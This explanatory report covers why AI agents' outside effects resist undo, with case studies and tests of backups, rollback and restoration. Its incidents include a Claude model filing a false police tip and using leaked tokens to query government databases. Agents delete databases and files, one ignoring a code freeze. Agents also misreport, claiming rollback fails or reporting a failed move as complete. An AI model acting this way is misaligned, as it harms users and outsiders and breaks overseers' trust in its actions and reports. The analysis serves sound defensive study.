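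Pessimistic logging saves each unpredictable event, such as an incoming request, to disk before the system acts on it. Output can then leave immediately, but waiting for the disk at every step is slow. Strom and Yemini's optimistic method lets the computers keep working while events are saved in the background, and tracks which results depend on events that aren't yet on disk. If a crash loses an event, the system rolls back everything that depended on it. Only output to the outside world has to wait until the events it depends on are on disk.

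Cordon's outbox works in much the same way, holding an agent's messages until the end of a task. In the classic problem of crashing servers, the program is correct and the machine fails, so a message is safe to send once a record of sending it is sure to survive a crash. But an agent may send something false even when its machine works perfectly. A record of the message doesn't help the person who reads it, so someone has to judge the content while the message is still in the outbox.

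The classic methods also rely on a restarted program behaving the same way when it receives the same recorded events. A restored agent may act slightly differently and so repeat an outside action in a new form.

### Sent messages

On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description," although it had seen nobody.

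Anthropic had its Claude model invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms. The page contained no description of the killer for a witness to match. Anthropic judged that the model was producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone.

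The list of forbidden actions is a check before action, and it failed because it covered only what its writers had thought of, which is how Weld and Etzioni's constraints can fail too. Undo would not have worked either, because the tip would have stayed in the police department's records even if Anthropic had restored the model's machine, files and conversation to their state at 11:26 p.m.

The police found the tip in October, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with others that had "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of the outcome, but the outcome depended on how the police site handled the tip, which Anthropic did not control.

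The general remedy for a false message is to compensate by sending a correction. The sender has to know about the message first, and Anthropic didn't discover this one until September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, so an investigator following up on the tip would have had nobody to call. The police say they were told on October 7, while Anthropic says October 8. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

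If a detective had read the tip on July 19, they could have dropped the lead after a correction in October. But the correction wouldn't have recovered the hours already spent on it, or undone a visit to a victim's family with news of a possible witness. This harm grows with every day before the correction, so for messages, detecting a mistake quickly matters about as much as the remedy itself.

In a second case from the same disclosures, Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form, according to a New York Times report cited by Stan (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. Luckily, the department processed none of them. Stan also reports that US officials then told AI companies to notify the parties affected by security incidents involving their models. When nobody can reverse an effect, notifying people may be most of what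 a company can do.

Unsend features help less than their name suggests. Some only delay sending. Gmail's "Undo Send", for example, holds an email for up to 30 seconds so that the user can cancel it. This is staging with a short timer, and it works if someone is watching, but an agent may send its email in the middle of a long job, while the user is away.

Some services let a sender delete a message after delivery, but the recipient may already have read it, seen a preview on a locked phone or forwarded it. If an agent emails an unpublished `paper.tex` to the wrong person, the user may only be able to ask that person to delete it.

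For the same reason, Waghmare and Sufi keep such messages in R4 even where the sender can delete them. The classifier has to decide before the agent sends anything, when nobody can know how soon the recipient will open the message. The rule therefore looks harsh when a message is deleted after ten seconds and nobody has opened it.

### Payments, orders and other API calls

An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests a service accepts from other programs. When an agent makes an API call, the service writes the result into its own records, which the user's saved copies don't include.

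Suppose an agent at a small company orders 100 chairs instead of 10 at 9:00. At 9:30 the user notices and restores the agent's machine to its 8:55 state. This erases the order confirmation from the disk and the order from the conversation, but the supplier still has an order for 100 chairs. The restoration also makes matters slightly worse, because it erases the order number the user needs to cancel. A user in this position should copy the record of outside calls off the machine before rolling anything back.

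How much the company can recover depends on how far the order has progressed. At 9:30 the supplier may cancel it free of charge. Once the chairs are on a truck, the company probably pays for shipping in both directions. If the supplier has cut the fabric to order, the company may not be able to cancel at all. As with Stripe's payments, the cheaper remedies expire first.

A refund also may not undo everything the payment caused. Suppose an agent's mistaken order takes $5,000 from a company's account, and the rent payment fails the next day for lack of money. The supplier returns the $5,000 a week later, but the company still owes the landlord a late fee, and the landlord may still think less of the company. Waghmare and Sufi point out more generally that the existence of a refund or delete operation doesn't show that all the consequences are limited.

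A refund can itself be a mistake, as when an AI agent in customer service refunds the wrong customer. The shop usually can't pull the money back out of the customer's account, so it has to ask for it, and the customer may not answer. An operation that compensates for an error in one task may therefore be close to irreversible in another. Whoever decides which tools an agent may use freely for cleanup should consider that some of them move money.

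Developers of agent software know that their rewind features don't reach outside services. Zheng and colleagues report that Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, warns that a rewind can't undo external effects. Users of the kit have complained that a rewind restores the agent's session but not the outside service. The agent then works from incorrect information about the world and has no reason to suspect the error.

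### Production databases

A production database holds the live data of a running service, such as a shop's customers, prices and orders. Unlike the supplier's records, it belongs to the user, who can copy it. Changes to it still count as external effects because a project's checkpoints usually leave the database out, and because it is connected to people and services that no copy includes.

The basic protection is a regular full copy. Many databases also keep a log of every change. In point-in-time recovery, an administrator restores the last full copy, and the database replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as one minute before the damage.

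Suppose a shop receives 60 orders an hour and makes a full copy of its data at 2:00 every night. At 14:00, an agent updating the price list accidentally divides every price by ten, and the owner notices at 17:00.

- With only the nightly copy, restoring the database removes everything since 2:00. That is 15 hours of orders, or 900, and 720 of them came in before the agent did anything wrong.
- With point-in-time recovery, the owner can return to 13:59. This removes about 180 orders, which customers placed in good faith at the wrong prices.
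- The owner can also restore the old data beside the live database and copy back only the prices. This keeps all 900 orders. It takes more skill, and it works only because the damage is confined to one column that nobody else has changed since.

Restoring the database also takes time. If it holds 500 GB and the backup system delivers 200 MB a second, copying alone takes about 42 minutes, and replaying the log adds to that. A shop that closes for those 42 minutes misses about 40 more orders. Engineers usually set separate limits on how much recent data they can lose and how long they can be offline.

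Neither figure includes the effects of the bad prices. By 17:00 the payment service has charged 180 customers a tenth of the proper amount, the shop has emailed 180 confirmations, and the warehouse has started packing. If the owner restores the whole database to 13:59, these orders vanish from the shop's records, but the customers still have their confirmations and the bank still has the charges. Like the bank server that restarted at noon, the shop has returned to a consistent state that omits promises it made. Somebody then has to decide whether to honor, amend or cancel each of the 180 orders.

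A case from July 2026 shows how an agent can cause such damage with a command that sounds harmless. A developer was reworking a personal website with Claude Opus 5 and had connected the agent directly to the site's live database, which ran on the hosting service Supabase. The agent was allowed to run commands and repair the database's structure. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on a Russian security news site, gives the sequence:

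1. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`. Prisma is a toolkit for managing databases, and this command compares two versions of a database's structure.
2. The command accepts the address of a "shadow database", a scratch database in which Prisma replays the project's migrations, the files that record each change to the structure. The agent gave it the address of the live database.
3. Prisma emptied the live database, as it does with any shadow database, and began to rebuild the tables from the project's migration files.
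4. Those files were out of date. They didn't mention two of the tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, so these disappeared completely.

The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and its users, reviews and likes. Within minutes the agent noticed, stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame.

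Backups and data that survived elsewhere saved most of the content. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* describes that content as "recovered or rebuilt"; the developer had to reconstruct parts of the site and refill it with data. On a site with paying customers, the same reset could also have locked people out of their accounts and cut off any program that relied on a key in the `ApiKey` table.

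This account comes from one user's Reddit post, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution. The mechanism is more credible because Prisma itself confirms it. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on the company's blog, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Prisma usually creates and deletes this database itself, but hosting services often don't permit that, so the developer has to supply an address. Entering the production database's address in the shadow database field is enough to erase real data.

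This case is hard to classify by whether the action can be undone, because the command's name is misleading. In most programs, `diff` only compares things, so a classifier that went by the name would put the command in R0, and a person asked to approve it would probably agree. The command was destructive only because of its argument, a long address that looks much like any other.

Madden blames the tools more than the agents and describes a third option besides checking and undoing, which is to remove the dangerous operation. Prisma 8, the new version that the post promotes, compares two recorded versions of the database's structure without connecting to any database, so there is no shadow database to confuse with the live one. The post is advertising, but its argument is good, since a command that can't delete data needs neither a check beforehand nor a backup. Madden concedes that no tool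 can stop an agent that has the database's password from opening its own connection and running its own commands.

Prisma plans a service that will run migrations on the agent's behalf, so that the agent never holds the database password. On request, it will test a migration on a copy of the production database, and it will make a backup immediately before the real run. If somebody noticed the damage at once, restoring that backup would lose almost no data. The backup wouldn't contain orders that arrived between the damage and its discovery.

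### Leaked credentials

A credential is a password, key or access token that lets a program into a service. Agents regularly use credentials to call APIs, and they can leak one by writing it into a file that other people can read.

Suppose an agent puts a key for a cloud storage account into `config.py`, commits the file to git at 10:00 and uploads the commit to a public repository at 10:01. At 10:20 the user notices and runs `git revert`. Git adds a new commit in which the file no longer contains the key, but the 10:00 commit stays in the history, where anyone can open it and read the key. Keeping every version helps when a user needs to recover a deleted paper, but here it leaves the key exposed.

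The user can also rewrite the history to remove the 10:00 commit, but this cleans only the main copy. Anyone who cloned the repository (downloaded it with its history) in those twenty minutes still has the old commit. On a hosting service such as GitHub, it may also survive in other users' forks (their own online copies), in pull requests (where people propose and discuss changes) and in cached pages. The user can ask for some of these copies to be removed, but cannot find every clone.

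The user remedies the leak by creating a new key, moving every program over to it and switching off the old one at the storage company. This is compensation, because the old key is still exposed but no longer works.

Creating a new key before disabling the leaked one keeps the user's programs running, but the leaked key still works until they have switched over. Disabling the leaked key first shuts out a thief immediately but breaks every program that depends on it, including some the user may have forgotten. If the key has been public for twenty minutes, it's usually better to accept the outage.

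Replacing the key doesn't undo what somebody already did with it. A person who used it at 10:05 to download customer records still has the records. They may also have found other passwords in the storage account, in which case the user has to replace those too, along with any others those passwords exposed. The storage company's access log, if it keeps one, may show which files somebody requested, but not where the files went next.

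Two of Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026 show how little effort it takes to use an exposed token. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's online property map and used them to contact the server behind the map directly. In the other case, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the usual fee. Nobody had asked the model to look for credentials for their own sake, but the tokens were in files it could read and it had a task to finish. To the agencies that owned the tokens, this was an outsider using a leaked key, and replacing the tokens afterwards wouldn't take back the data.

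If the user notices the key before uploading the commit, the commit has not left the machine, and removing the key from the local history nearly undoes the mistake. However, an agent that runs on a hosted model will probably have already sent the key to the model's provider as part of its context. Whether that counts as a disclosure depends on how much the user trusts the provider.

A leaked credential is easier to remedy than most other leaked secrets, because the service that accepts it can stop doing so. A patient's diagnosis or an unpublished paper can't be replaced with a new one, so none of the harm from leaking it can be undone this way.

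### When restoring the agent repeats the effect

Rollback can also add to the harm. An agent returned to a checkpoint from before an outside call loses its memory of the call and may make it again.

Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that transfers $500. The agent makes up a unique reference for the transfer, the bank sends the money, and the agent then crashes. The software restarts the agent from a checkpoint just before the transfer, so it makes the transfer again and the recipient gets $1,000 in total.

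Banks and payment services have a standard defence against repeated requests, which is not to pay again if a request has the same reference as an earlier one. This works for ordinary programs, which can be written to send the same request on a retry. A language model writes the request again and is likely to produce a new reference, so the bank treats the retry as a new payment. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't solve this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

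They tested this with Claude Code's rewind feature, using the open model Qwen3-32B in place of Claude and simulated outside services. The agent repeated the outside action in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one, so the restore clearly caused the repetition. The test doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because the checkpoint always came just before the irreversible step, and a restored agent was bound to reach that step again.

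There are signs that repeated outside calls aren't rare. Zheng and colleagues collected at least 45 reports of related problems across 12 widely used agent tools and frameworks, including emails sent again and cards charged twice. None of the 12 guarantees that an outside call happens exactly once. Complaints on public forums don't show how often these problems occur, and more popular tools will naturally attract more complaints.

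A rollback can restore used permissions in the same way. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's records. If somebody rewinds the agent to the moment before it used the approval, the agent has the approval again but doesn't remember using it. It may then use the approval for a deletion that the manager never authorized. In the tests, reusing the approval worked both times when the outside service checked only that the approval was genuine, and failed every time when the service kept a list of used approvals. Services that issue such approvals should keep the list themselves, where the user's rollback can't change it.

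The old rule about output can prevent the repeated payment. The model's choice of reference is unpredictable, so the software around the model should save the complete request before sending it. After a crash, the software can resend the saved request with the same reference, and the bank will recognize it as a repeat. This works when the user wants the same payment, but not when the user rewound the agent to pay somebody else.

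*ACRFence* proposes a way to tell the two apart. It would log every irreversible call outside the agent's own memory. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log:

- If the new call means the same as a logged one, the agent receives the old answer and nothing happens outside.
- If it differs in substance, for example in the recipient, the software blocks it until someone confirms that this is a deliberate new attempt.
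- If it relies on a spent approval, the software tells the agent so before the call goes out.

Zheng and colleagues haven't built this yet, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be deceived. The first part of the idea already exists in Crab, a checkpoint tool for agent sandboxes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes how Crab gives a restored agent stored responses so that it doesn't repeat completed actions. The same paper points to a related problem with the stop button, and to SoundGate, a tool that measures whether stopping an agent suppresses the effects that outsiders would see.

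A careful user can do a simple version of this manually by telling a rewound agent what it has already sent, paid and ordered before letting it continue. But the user has to know what the agent did, which is hard to keep track of when it made sixty calls in an hour.

The survey *Always-On Agents* suggests that research on agents has paid little attention to these effects. The works it covers concentrate on what agents store and look up, and much less on how to repair or take back what they stored. The survey describes its collection as a scoped map rather than a full census, but a field with that emphasis probably hasn't made much progress on payments and messages.

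The survey suggests that a record for this purpose should link each of an agent's outside commitments to the stored information that authorized it. If a user discovers that an agent has relied on a wrong address since March, the record would list every parcel and letter sent there, so the user would know whom to contact. With only a log of commands, the user would have to work this out.

The remedies for external effects, and what remains after each, are as follows:

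| Effect | Partial remedy | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Message, form or email sent to an outsider | Cancel it during a short delay, delete it where the service allows, or send a correction | What readers have learned, and whatever they did before the correction |
| Payment or order | Cancel early, and later refund or return | Fees, shipping, time, and knock-on costs such as a missed rent payment |
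| Refund to the wrong customer | Ask the customer to pay again | The money, if the customer doesn't |
| Damage to a production database | Restore a full copy and replay the log to just before the damage | Good data written since then, hours of service, and anything that people or other systems did because of the bad data |
| Leaked credential | Replace the key and switch off the old one | Data that somebody has already taken, and an outage while programs move over |
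| Leaked private information | Delete the public copy and tell the people affected | The secrecy itself |
| Outside action repeated after a restore | Send the saved request with its original reference, or return the logged answer | Whatever remains after compensating for the duplicate, if the service accepted it |

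## Whether the saved copy survives and restores the right state

Much of what an agent can damage is data that can be copied, but a copy doesn't guarantee recovery. The agent may destroy the copy along with the original. Whoever restores the data may make things worse. Even a restoration that works as designed may erase changes people have made since the copy was made.

### Whether the agent can reach the copy

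PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent erased its production database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, says that the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine job in a test environment:

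1. The agent came across a credential that didn't match. It decided by itself to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
2. It looked for an access token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and didn't know that it could also delete disks.
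3. It sent Railway's API a single request, `volumeDelete`. The API ran the deletion immediately, without asking for confirmation.
4. The volume held the live database. It also held the volume's own backups, which went with it.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked.

The newest backup that Crane could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe was still billing customers who had signed up in the past three months, but PocketOS's restored database had no accounts for them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

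In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered the database an AI agent had deleted and that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a post in which Crane confirmed the recovery on April 27, three days after the deletion.

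Crane says the call deleted the backups, and cites a line in Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says the call made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who haven't set up backups. The recovered data seems most likely to have come from there, though this isn't stated outright in the post.

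They also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious, and Crane's token had the widest access.

By either account, the agent could delete everything that the customer could see. An off-site copy would have been safe because the customer's credentials didn't give access to it, but that also meant Crane couldn't restore from such a copy or find out whether it existed. This kind of backup fails Waghmare and Sufi's condition that the actor can restore the old state without another person stepping in, and as a result the customer spent a weekend on manual work.

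A support request from eleven days earlier shows how little a customer could count on it. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) had two volumes attached at the same location, which stopped the database from starting, and removed the wrong one with the same API call. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, which also sends the user an email with a restoration link. The employee didn't mention disaster backups. The customer didn't mention an agent, so this may have been a human mistake.

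Railway's *Changelog #0288* announces that deleting a volume through the API is now a soft delete that can be undone for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. According to Abdelwahab, the company also delays deleting the backups.

A 48-hour soft delete would have been enough for PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. It helps less with data that people rarely open. If an agent deletes a volume of old invoices at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. The soft delete also covers only deleted volumes. If an agent logs in to the database and empties every table, the volume itself is not deleted, so there is nothing in the 48-hour queue to restore.

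Backups in the same volume as the data could still reverse a bad price update, for example, so Crane's complaint that they protect against nothing that matters is too strong. But they can't help when somebody deletes the whole volume.

Git has the same weakness, because it normally keeps a project's history in a `.git` folder inside the project. In September 2026, a developer working on Windows asked Claude Code to update a mirror, a second copy of a project. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the developer's account:

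1. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that deleted the old mirror.
2. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk.
3. The script left the junctions alone but went through them, and deleted files in the live project on the other side.
4. It ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were files in the old mirror, which leaves 48,218 in the live project.

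SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the script also corrupted the object database in `.git`, where git stores every saved version of every file, and that the history was unrecoverable. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

The script went through more than 500 files a second, so nobody watching the screen could have saved much. Claude Code's sandbox limits which files a command can touch, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. A remote copy of the repository would have survived this script, but it might not survive an agent that also has the user's password for the server, since git lets a user with enough permission overwrite a remote branch.

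An automatic save can also copy the damage. In *claude code ate my repo*, spikelab describes setting up scripts that added each edited file to git and made a commit whenever the agent stopped. At some point git's index, the list of files for the next commit, disappeared. The next script to run created a new index with only one file in it, and the script after that committed it. The previous commit had 876 files, so git recorded one change and 875 deletions.

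As long as git's storage was intact, the previous commit still held everything, so an owner who noticed the damage could go back to it. With a backup system that discards old copies, the owner has limited time to notice. If it saves once a night and keeps seven copies, all seven contain the damage after a week.

The copy may also not work. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, from the production company's server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated the claim, which came from anonymous sources, and quoted the broadcaster, TV4, as saying the cause was "the human factor". Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4's investigation found human error and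 no AI involvement. The program director blamed a failed backup.

The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again. According to WinFuture's *Ganze Staffel einer TV-Serie gelöscht?* (2026), insiders put the loss at several hundred days of work, and TV4 moved the premiere from November 22 to 2027. The production company's head declined to comment and referred questions to TV4, so only the broadcaster's account of the cause is public.

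The case is therefore poor evidence about agents but better evidence about backups, because nobody disputes that the company's backup system failed when the editors needed it. None of the reports explains how it failed. A company can test its backups in advance by restoring something every month, such as one episode, and playing it.

### Who should do the restoring

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, but the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and it restored the data.

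The Stack (2025) was less sympathetic, pointing out that Replit's beginner's guide described the rollback feature, that "production" was a grand word for a project Lemkin had quickly put together to test the tool, and that he hadn't published the full sequence of prompts. These points may be fair, but the agent's advice was still wrong. A user who believed it might have started re-entering the records by hand, or deleted the project and with it the only means of recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that in future the right response would be to challenge such a statement.

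Days later a user of Google's Gemini CLI lost files in a different way. The user had asked it to rename the current folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, reconstructs the sequence:

1. The agent tried to create the subfolder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded.
2. It moved the files one by one to the folder that didn't exist, and lost each of them.
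3. It listed the old folder, found it empty, and reported that this part of the job was complete.

Vanlightly doesn't explain why moving the files destroyed them. The likely reason is that move commands usually treat a destination that isn't an existing folder as a new name for the file. Each file would then take the missing folder's name and overwrite the one before it, leaving only the last.

The user then asked the agent to reverse what it had done. The agent's conversation history described a folder full of files, but the disk had no such folder, so the agent searched and apologized but could not reverse its actions. The obvious fix, moving everything back from the subfolder, was useless because the files had never been there. Sah and colleagues' distinction between the text a tool returns and the change it makes matters here because the agent was planning its recovery from a wrong record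 of its own actions.

Vanlightly argues that agents usually cause damage through "mental model drift", meaning that their picture of the world is wrong. An agent that tries to repair the damage works from the same picture, so the same error is likely to spoil the repair. Recovery should therefore rely on things that don't depend on the agent being right, such as a journal that logs each operation before it runs, data that keeps its old versions, and backups that the agent can read but not change. Vanlightly also wants designers to decide in advance who carries out the repair, and suggests that in some cases it should be a person.

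A case from August 2026 supports this argument. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a developer who asked the agent to back up a Windows computer. The agent was using a Unix-style shell, in which the folder `C:\Users` appears as `/c/Users`. It apparently mistook this path for a misplaced temporary backup it had made, and ran `rm -rf` on it. The path was the developer's own profile folder, with all their documents and settings, and the developer says the agent apologized for a "typo".

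Nothing had gone seriously wrong until the agent tried to fix a problem. Weld and Etzioni's planner would have checked the clean-up step for harm like any other step, but the check wouldn't have helped if the planner had also believed the folder was a stray backup.

Abdelwahab similarly observes from Railway's experience that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent "tends to keep going". Railway has an interest in stressing the agent's part in the deletion. Still, the PocketOS agent deleted the volume to fix something else, and Zhong and colleagues found that most agents in their reports carried on as though nothing had happened.

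Some agents do stop and report their mistakes. In the 48,000-file case, the agent told the developer to stop and read, then wrote *'I broke something'*, now the headline of Fadilpašić (2026). The script had already finished, so the message saved none of the deleted files. An early report can still help because it stops the user from saving new work on top of the damage, and it matters even more when a soft delete is about to expire. The agent that reset a live website database through Prisma also noticed and stopped within minutes.

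Some admissions are less useful. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude told William Baude, the law professor who lost a year of notes, that it had deleted the files through "my own carelessness", but the message began by agreeing that he was right to be angry. The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken only when Crane asked. Such explanations are also weak evidence of what caused the error, because the model writes them afterwards from the conversation, which may itself be wrong. The Gemini agent would have given a detailed but false account of where the files were.

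Agents can be quite good at restoring files and settings when something else keeps the records, as in the YoloFS and STRATUS trials. The agents in those systems did not have to remember the earlier state. This is compatible with Vanlightly's argument, which is about where the information comes from and who controls the copies. His argument is less of an objection to an agent that runs a tested restore command.

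Letting an agent restore data itself can also limit the damage, because it can act quickly. At 3 a.m. it can restore a deleted folder in a few seconds, while the user might not notice the problem until morning, when other programs may already have failed because the files were missing. If only the agent has touched the folder, it is sensible to let it restore from a snapshot that it can't delete, and to have it tell the user. If other people may have changed the data since the snapshot, a person should probably decide, because even a correct restoration can do harm.

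### What a restoration does to later work

PocketOS probably had this problem. It went back into service with the three-month-old backup, and the recovered data arrived a day or two later. Any reservation that a rental office entered in between existed only in the database restored from the backup. Replacing that database with the recovered one would have lost those reservations, so somebody presumably had to combine the two.

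According to the version of Replit's guide that The Stack quoted in 2025, a rollback discarded everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits and any database changes.

Waghmare and Sufi tested how different ways of restoring a file treat later work. An agent edited a file, and in some trials another edit followed. They then tried three methods:

- Put the whole saved copy back, whatever has happened since.
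- Put the saved copy back only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit.
- Carry out a three-way merge.

A three-way merge can undo an agent's edit while keeping later changes to the same file. Suppose the agent rewrites paragraph 2 of `paper.tex` and a co-author then corrects paragraph 9. The program takes the agent's version as the base and compares it with the copy saved before the agent's edit and with the current file. The first comparison gives the change that restores the old paragraph 2, and the second gives the co-author's correction. The program can apply both because they affect different lines. If the co-author had corrected the paragraph that the agent rewrote, the changes would clash and the program would have to stop.

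They ran each combination on four versions of the file, with different character sets and line endings, and all four gave the same result:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Put the whole copy back | Put it back only if nothing changed | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Somebody edited a separate paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
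| Somebody edited the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

The merge is the best of the three, and the check for later changes is a reasonable fallback. Neither can resolve overlapping edits, so a person has to do that.

A merge can also give a bad result when the edits don't overlap. If the agent renames a variable and a colleague then uses the new name in a different function, undoing the rename merges cleanly but breaks the program, because the colleague's code still uses a name that no longer exists. Waghmare and Sufi also made their edits one after another, so their tests didn't cover the case where someone saves a file between the check and the restoration.

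Git has comparable traps. The usual way to undo the latest commit and keep the work is a soft reset, `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, which moves the branch back by one commit but leaves the files and the list of staged changes alone. In their tests this worked for an ordinary commit. It went wrong in two other situations:

- The commit completed a merge of two branches. While a merge is pending, git keeps small marker files that record which other branch is involved, and it removes them when the user commits. The soft reset brought back the files and the branch but not the markers. If the user then commits again, git records an ordinary commit with no link to the other branch, and a later merge may raise the same conflicts a second time.
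- A colleague committed something after the agent did. `HEAD~1` means "one before the latest", so the reset took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk.

To prevent the mix-up with the colleague's commit, the software checks before resetting that the latest commit is still the agent's. If it isn't, the software leaves the branch alone.

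Losses through git also happen outside tests. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* (yurukusa, 2026) describes three apparently unconnected users who reported between April 25 and May 8, 2026, that Claude Code had run git commands that destroyed their uncommitted work.

In one of the database tests, the agent creates a table in SQLite, somebody else adds a row to it, and the software undoes the agent's action by dropping the table. The restoration passes its own check because the database matches its earlier state exactly, but the other person's row is gone. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a restoration has to pass two tests, one for whether the mistake is gone and one for whether legitimate later changes survive.

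Changes to existing rows turned out to be easier to undo safely than the tool's irreversible rating (R4) suggests. The tool makes each change final before it returns, so the database's own `ROLLBACK` command comes too late to do anything. But if the software has saved the old value, it can send a conditional update. Say an agent changes the price of a lamp from 50 to 5. The reverse is

`UPDATE prices SET price = 50 WHERE item = 'lamp' AND price = 5`

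If nobody has changed the lamp's price since, this restores the old one. If somebody has corrected it to 55, the condition doesn't match and the database leaves the 55 in place. In the tests, the update restored the row when it was untouched, even if someone had edited a different row, and left it alone when it had changed. A shop whose agent had divided every price by ten could repair its price list this way without losing any orders, provided it had saved the old prices first.

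Unsaved text in a browser is harder to protect because its survival depends on several programs. A browser agent may close a tab where the user has half-written a message. Waghmare and Sufi built test pages that saved text in different ways, closed the tab and looked for the text again. Reopening a closed tab uses the browser's history feature, while an agent that simply went back to the page would open the address afresh.

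| How the page keeps the text | Reopened tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopened tab, Safari | Address opened afresh, all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | All of it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Storage that lasts for the session | All of it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Local storage, updated at every change | All of it | All of it | All of it |
| Local storage, first edit only | All of it | First edit only | First edit only |
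| Formatted text editor, no saving | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Restarting the browser caused more loss. In Chromium and Firefox, only the page that saved at every change restored the full text, and even that page did not restore it with a new browser profile.

The differences between browsers may come from how they were tested. Two ran without a visible window and under a program's control, while the researchers operated Safari through its ordinary menus, and the versions and settings also differed. The more useful finding is that none of the three browsers recovered unsaved text from a formatted editor, which many webmail and document sites use. Recovering a comment once by reopening a tab therefore doesn't show that an agent could do the same with an email. Many webmail and document sites also save drafts on their own servers, but the tests didn't cover those drafts.

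These were all small, artificial tests that the researchers chose to check specific claims about recovery. They are good evidence that a procedure can fail in a particular way, but they don't measure how often real restorations erase somebody's work.

### What the incident reports can't tell us

The incidents are similarly limited as evidence, because nobody counts the runs in which an agent deletes what it should without trouble. If two agents each produce ten disaster stories in a year, but one runs a million times and the other a hundred million times, the second is a hundred times safer per run even though the news coverage looks the same.

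Quick recoveries rarely make the news, so news coverage will overrepresent failed backups. PocketOS is unusual because both the loss and the recovery were reported. Publicity may also have helped the recovery, since Crane's case attracted wide attention and the customer in the support thread got a short refusal, but two cases are too few to tell.

Several of the accounts also rest on one person's word:

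- The 48,000-file story comes from a Reddit post that its writer later deleted, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the number of files. The many articles about it don't add evidence, because they repeat the post or each other.
- The profile-folder story also comes from one Reddit post. The developer wrote that the agent had wiped the entire drive, while the command that they quoted covers only the profile folder.
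- The user who lost files to Gemini CLI has taken down the original post, so readers now depend on Vanlightly's reconstruction and on the passages it quotes.
- The TV story began with anonymous sources, and the broadcaster's investigation then contradicted the part about the agent.

PocketOS is the best documented case because the customer and the hosting company both published accounts and agree on the request the agent sent and what it did to the live data.

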